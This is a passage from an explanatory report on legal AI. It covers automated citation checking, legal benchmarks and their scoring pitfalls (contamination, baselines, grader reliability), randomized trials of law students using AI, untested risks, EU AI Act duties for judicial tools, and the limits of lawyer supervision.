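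Together, those two figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. The share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are likely to be rarer than in the test, in which about a quarter of the citations contained one. A clerk using the software would spend much of the time dismissing false alarms, and might start to ignore its warnings.

GPT-5 reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misdescribed rulings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The result for misdescribed rulings may be too optimistic, because the researchers created many of these errors by changing the meaning of correct statements. A more natural error is to cite a ruling on the right subject that makes a different point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that leading models accepted such citations 40% to 63% of the time.

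A checker also needs access to the relevant documents. Some of GPT-5's failures occurred because page numbers or rulings were not freely available, which puts people without commercial subscriptions at a disadvantage too. Publishing official page numbers with the free text of rulings would help both automated checkers and these readers.

### Checks by clerks and developers

When filers do not check their citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. A clerk can look up 15 citations in a few minutes, but reading the rulings to see whether they support the argument could take hours. A judge's own staff can also introduce errors, as the withdrawn orders of 2025 show.

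Courts can make citations easier to check by requiring filers to point to the exact passage. In SASC v. School Supply Connection (2024), which Liu and colleagues cite, a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard citations without page references. A page reference doesn't prove that the passage supports the argument, but it lets a clerk read one page instead of forty. Filers who have never opened the ruling must also do so or risk giving a page that is obviously wrong.

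The most practical approach is to use software to check that cited cases exist and that their names and quotations are correct, use a citator to find overruled cases, and have a person interpret each ruling. Courts could check their own drafts the same way before publication.

Developers can run the automatic checks on a judgment corpus before training. They should remove withdrawn rulings and label any citation that a court has identified as fake, while keeping the ruling that exposed it. If the lookup cannot find a citation, marking it as unverified would be safer than deleting the whole ruling, because the cited case may be real but unpublished.

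## How legal models are tested, and what the scores show

Developers usually support their claims about a legal model with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. These scores depend heavily on the kind of task. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, which covers mostly short questions, Claude Fable 5.1 and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost level, at 88.5% and 87.4%. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, where a model must find sources and write a supported answer, they scored 55.3% and 20.7%.

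### What the tests ask

The simplest items test legal knowledge. One LegalBench question asks where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the notice that begins a lawsuit. One answer named Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, and mentioned Rule 4 only at the end, so it was marked wrong.

In other tests, a model must apply rules to facts. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,537 questions from law exams at the University of Zurich. Some require an essay, while in others the model reads several statements and picks the option that lists exactly the correct ones. An item based on Verrin's case might include "The court must give credit for the confession" and "The court may impose four years". Only the first is correct, because the penal code allows up to three years.

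*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on the same facts under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Chinese law may require a guardian to ratify the contract, California law may let the teenager cancel it, and German law may require the consent of a legal representative. The model also has to cite the law behind each answer.

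Vals AI's *CaseLaw* benchmark, now in its second version, tests how well models read Canadian rulings supplied to them. One type of question is which of several cases is the most relevant precedent for a situation. The benchmark doesn't test whether models can predict rulings. For that, researchers often use the Chinese criminal cases in CAIL2018, although the facts of those cases come from finished rulings.

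Open-ended work needs a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 649 Chinese legal questions. In one question, three creditors have claims on the same car. B holds a registered mortgage, C later took the car as a pledge, and D repaired it and kept it because nobody paid the bill. An answer earns 10 points for the correct order of payment (D, B, C) and 8 for explaining why B comes before C. It loses points if it puts D's claim below the others.

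Legal Research Bench requires models to search for sources and grades their answers with a rubric. In a sample task, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. The model has to find out whether the company may stop. The correct answer is no, because Virginia's rules on finance leases require payment even if the equipment is defective.

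| Test | Highest published score | Model | Results from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, all tasks | 88.56% | Claude Fable 5 | October 2026 |
| LEXam, multiple choice | 62.65% | GPT-5 | 2025 |
| LEXam, essays | 70.20 out of 100 | GPT-5 | 2025 |
| CrossLex, answers and citations together | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 |
| CaseLaw v2 | 79.31% | Grok 4.3 | May 2026 |
| CAIL2018, charge | 0.897 out of 1 | Qwen2.5-7B trained with JPO | August 2026 |
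| LexRubric | 75.21% | Kimi K2.6 | 2026 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.77% | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 |

The LEXam scores come from *LEXAM* (2025), an earlier version with 4,886 questions, and don't include this year's models. The CAIL2018 figure is from Kang and colleagues, whose model received a partial-credit score of 0.521 for predicting sentences in the same cases.

Small differences at the top of these tables mean little. On Legal Research Bench's 208 test questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's score corresponds to 116 correct answers, one more than each of the three models tied behind it. LexRubric reports no statistically significant difference between its top three models. On the 117 questions where every model scored below 75%, the best overall score was 51.3%.

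Scores also depend on the marking rule. Legal Research Bench counts an answer as correct only if it satisfies every item in its rubric, which has about nine items on average. If a model satisfied each item 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 56% of the questions. Omissions probably cluster in difficult questions, so a model that passes 56% may satisfy fewer than 94% of the items. The 44% of answers that fail can still be partly correct. Vals AI defends the strict rule by arguing that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it seems sound but omits a critical point.

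Models scored lowest on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. Across all models, the pass rate was 20.7% on these questions and 28.4% overall. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average.

### Why published rulings make leaky tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If a model has memorized the answers to a quarter of a test's questions and gets 60% of the rest right, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. An equally capable model that had never seen the test would score 60%.

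Published rulings are especially likely to have this problem. Several databases may hold copies of the same ruling, and later rulings, news reports and textbooks repeat its outcome, so deleting the test case from the training data is not enough. If a test asked for the district court's sentence in Verrin's case, a model could have learned the answer from the appeal ruling. CAIL2018 has been public for eight years, so any model trained on Chinese web text may have seen its cases with their outcomes. The LEXam questions come from exams that the university had posted on its website.

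Closely related items in the training and test data can cause a similar problem. CrossLex has seven sets of facts for each of 55 legal issues. All the questions about one set of facts are in the same part of the data, but different sets of facts on the same issue could be split between the training and test parts. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the training part, the models' citations improved substantially. Some of that improvement may have come from the models memorizing which statutes go with each issue.

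One remedy is a private test built from rulings issued after the model's training data ends. Vals did this with CaseLaw v2, using recent Canadian rulings and keeping the questions secret. Vals had replaced the first version because models were scoring almost 90% on it. No model had scored above 80% on the second version by May 2026, when Vals stopped testing new models on it.

Vals gave saturation as the reason, although the top score was only 79.31%. Newer models had stopped improving on older ones. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 69.88%, more than the much newer Claude Opus 4.7 (68.38%) and GPT-5.5 (66.24%). Scores may have levelled off because models share a weakness that the test exposes, or because some of the reference answers are debatable. Outsiders can't easily check the second explanation, because the questions are kept secret to prevent contamination.

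Private tests also go out of date quickly. A 2025 ruling can't be in the training data of a model trained in 2024, but it may be in the data of one trained in 2026, so the questions need regular replacement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that, outside law too, models reach near-maximum scores within months on tests whose makers expected them to stay difficult for years.

Software can also generate new questions. *OpenExempt* (2026) describes a system that creates bankruptcy problems on demand from the US Bankruptcy Code and computes the correct answers. The 13 models tested did much worse when a problem needed a longer chain of reasoning or contained confusing statements. This approach largely avoids memorized answers, but it works only where the law fixes a single answer.

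### The score for always giving the same answer

Suppose an appeal court dismisses 85 of every 100 appeals. A program that always answers "dismissed" scores 85% without reading any of the cases. A model that identifies 9 of the 15 successful appeals, but also predicts success for 9 of the 85 dismissed appeals, scores 85% too, even though it finds most of the successful ones.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving each outcome equal weight:

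balanced accuracy = (share of dismissed appeals predicted correctly + share of successful appeals predicted correctly) ÷ 2

| | Dismissed appeals predicted correctly | Successful appeals predicted correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dismissed" | 85 of 85 | 0 of 15 | 85% | 50% |
| The model | 76 of 85 | 9 of 15 | 85% | 74.7% |

A client cannot judge from balanced accuracy how far to trust a particular prediction. The model predicts success for 18 appeals, and half of those predictions are wrong. A useful report would therefore give both measures, the results for each outcome, and the score of a simple method such as counting words.

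Multiple-choice tests have a baseline too, because a model can guess. A common correction is:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

LEXam took 385 questions with five statements each and increased the number of answer options from 4 to 32, enough to cover every combination of true and false statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 35.6%. After correcting for guessing, the fall was from 58% to 34%, so fewer lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. A model can often find the right answer among four options by ruling out one or two statements, but with 32 options it has to judge all five correctly. A model that judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 35% of these questions right.

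### Who marks the answers

Lawyers often disagree about the quality of a legal answer. In *LEXAM*, three legally trained experts rated 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their ratings differed by almost two points on average. Such disagreement limits how precisely any test of legal essays can rank models.

Most benchmarks now use language models as graders because experts are expensive. LEXam uses three models and takes the lowest of their scores, to keep a model from favoring its own answers or those of a closely related model. It compared this combined grader with each of three experts in turn, using the average of the other two experts as the standard. The grader was closer to that average than the expert was for 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This is a good result, but the comparison favors a grader whose ratings are close to the average. An expert who noticed an error that the other two had missed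 would count as less accurate.

Rubrics make grading easier by replacing one overall rating with many yes-or-no judgments. On LexRubric, a Qwen model and human experts agreed on 79.4% of these judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as the formula above does, was 0.589. On Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three experts 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the average human reviewer.

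Even that level of agreement could still produce many errors under a strict marking rule, because a single disputed item can turn a pass into a fail. If the 87.4% applies to single rubric items and disagreements are independent, the grader would match the experts on all nine or so items in only about 28% of answers. Disagreements probably concentrate on a few debatable items, so the real figure is likely higher.

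The choice of grader could also favor particular models. Qwen models took second and third place on LexRubric with a Qwen grader. The researchers repeated the grading with three models from other companies, and each ranked at least 98.7% of model pairs in the same order as the Qwen grader did. This is strong evidence that the Qwen grader did not simply give Qwen models higher scores. A subtler problem is that the researchers screened the questions with Qwen models of three sizes, and repaired or removed any question on which the larger models did not do better. The test is therefore partly based on the assumption that larger models are better.

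The 8-billion-parameter version of LegalOne scored 65.1% on LexRubric, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 56.4%. The result supports the case for training on legal text, but two of LexRubric's lead researchers also helped create LegalOne, so a test by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

Professors at the University of Maryland graded exams written by OpenAI's o3 themselves, rather than with automatic graders, and used the same curve as for their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B. A year later, GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better and may have done worse, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams*. This might mean that models' legal analysis has plateaued, but a grading curve leaves little room for improvement above A+.

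### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model can reach the correct result but give an explanation that a lawyer would reject. In Kang and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on four-step explanations scored 0.871 for predicting the charge, but experts found its explanation of the charge satisfactory in only 59% of cases. After the full JPO training, the figures rose to 0.928 and 77%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but they suggest many correct charges came with poor explanations.

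CrossLex shows a similar gap for citations. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of the questions about a single legal system correctly, but its score fell to 59.8% when its citations counted too. The answers were nearly perfect partly because the researchers kept only questions on which three other models agreed. The low citation scores are harder to interpret because a model can lose credit for citing a relevant statute that is not on the approved list.

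Models also confused one jurisdiction's law with another's. When GPT-5.6 had to match separate conclusions to China, California and Germany, it got all three right in 43.7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 86.9%. A lawyer using GPT-5.6 could receive a rule that is stated accurately but comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

Changing a decisive fact tests a model's reasoning more directly. In the counterfactual test by Kang and colleagues, the untrained model changed its answer as the law requires in 43% of cases, the fine-tuned model in 61%, and the model with full JPO training in 83%.

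This test needs to be paired with one in which the edited fact should make no difference, as in JudiFair. A good model should reconsider Verrin's sentence if the case is edited so that he confessed a month after his arrest, but not if it is edited so that he came from a different village. A model that reacts to every edit might do well on the first test but would fail the second.

### Lawyers working with AI

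Benchmarks test a model alone, whereas most lawyers would use it as an assistant. Even the Vals study of legal research described by LawNext compared AI products with lawyers. Randomized trials compare people working with and without AI, although the two best-known ones used law students.

In the earlier trial, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had 60 students at the University of Minnesota do four tasks, such as drafting a complaint and a contract. They randomly chose which tasks each student did with GPT-4. In the later trial, published in 2025, Schwarcz and other colleagues gave students six tasks and compared work done without AI to work done with either o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, or Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. Graders in both trials marked the work without knowing who had used AI.

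| | GPT-4 trial | o1-preview and Vincent AI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or productivity | Tasks took about 12% to 32% less time | Productivity rose by 34% to 140% on the tasks with significant gains |
| Quality | Slight and inconsistent improvement | Clear improvement on most tasks |
| False statements | Not a main measure | More with o1-preview; about the same with Vincent AI as with no AI |

The productivity figures combine quality and speed, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Still, the later tools seem to have made the work better as well as faster. GPT-4 improved the weakest students' work the most, which suggests that experienced lawyers might gain less. All three tools are now well out of date, and current models could produce larger gains.

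### Risks that the scores leave out

*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on exam-style tests and quotes a remark that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day". None of the benchmarks above would reveal a sentencing disparity, because they don't compare similar defendants from different groups. They also don't measure whether a model can identify people in masked rulings or whether its stated confidence is accurate.

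LexRubric comes closest, with an ethics and safety category that includes overconfident advice. That category accounts for only 500 of the 12,337 rubric items, so it has little effect on the overall score. Kimi K2.6, the overall leader, scored 42.6% in it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.7%.

A developer could cover the missing risks with a release test, run before anyone uses the model on real cases. The table outlines one.

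| Risk | Test | Result to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing disparity | Change a legally irrelevant fact, such as residence, and run each version several times | Average change in sentence for each group, beyond the variation between identical runs |
| Insensitivity to the law | Change a decisive fact | Share of answers that change as the law requires |
| Exposure of people | Ask the model to identify people in masked rulings, with and without web search, while a court holds the answers | Correct and false identifications |
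| False accusations | Ask about a sample of judges and lawyers who appear in the training data | Share of answers that wrongly connect them with a crime |
| Poor calibration | Ask for probabilities on settled and contested questions | Calibration error for each type |
| False authority | Have lawyers read the cited rulings | Invented and misgrounded citations, counted separately |

Tests need to be large enough to detect rare failures. If a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer who tested 300 masked rulings and found that nobody was exposed could therefore claim only that the rate was probably below 1%.

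Before running the test, the developer should also decide which results would block a release, since it is tempting to excuse a bad result afterwards. The disparity limits can differ between forecasts for lawyers and recommendations to judges.

### What the EU requires of tools for judges

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. This would cover a model that recommends Verrin's sentence to a judge, but not software that only masks rulings for publication, which the act classes as ancillary administrative work. The category is limited to use by or for judicial authorities and similar use in alternative dispute resolution, so it normally excludes research tools for law firms.

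Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must keep technical documentation, make the system log its activity, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A public body such as a court must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

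The act sets no minimum accuracy for these tools and names no benchmark. Providers of judicial systems generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. A provider could therefore report a high score on a test like LegalBench without having looked for discrimination in its training rulings. The release test above would provide much better evidence that it had looked.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. These amendments are separate from the Digital Omnibus proposals on personal data, which are still under negotiation.

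### Whether a supervising lawyer is enough

Developers of tools for lawyers can reply that such extensive testing is unnecessary, because a qualified person reviews everything before it reaches a client or a court. This argument is reasonable when checking an answer is much quicker than producing it. In the trailer case, a lawyer could open the Virginia statute and confirm in a few minutes that the payments remain due.

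Omissions are harder to catch, because a lawyer may have to repeat the research to notice that an exception is missing. Many answers in Legal Research Bench satisfied most of the rubric but left out one or two required points.

The evidence that supervision catches errors is mixed. Students using o1-preview submitted work with more false statements than students without AI, although they could have checked it first. Those using Vincent AI submitted about as many as students without AI. Vincent AI may have made checking easier by giving access to sources, or it may have made fewer mistakes. Hundreds of lawyers have filed false citations, and two US federal judges issued orders containing AI errors. These cases show that supervision can fail, but not how often, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers catch.

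Better models may also make supervisors less careful. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a serious error and a lawyer catches 80% of them, so 2% get through. If a new model makes serious errors in only 4% of answers, but the lawyer comes to trust it and catches only 40% of them, then 2.4% get through. Koenecke and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks for both lawyers and judges. A developer could measure the effect by planting errors in a model's drafts and comparing the share that practicing lawyers catch when they are new to the tool with the share they catch after several months.

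The developers' reply also does not apply to people who use a legal model without a lawyer. These users often can't judge whether an answer is right, and most of the people courts have caught citing invented cases had no lawyer.
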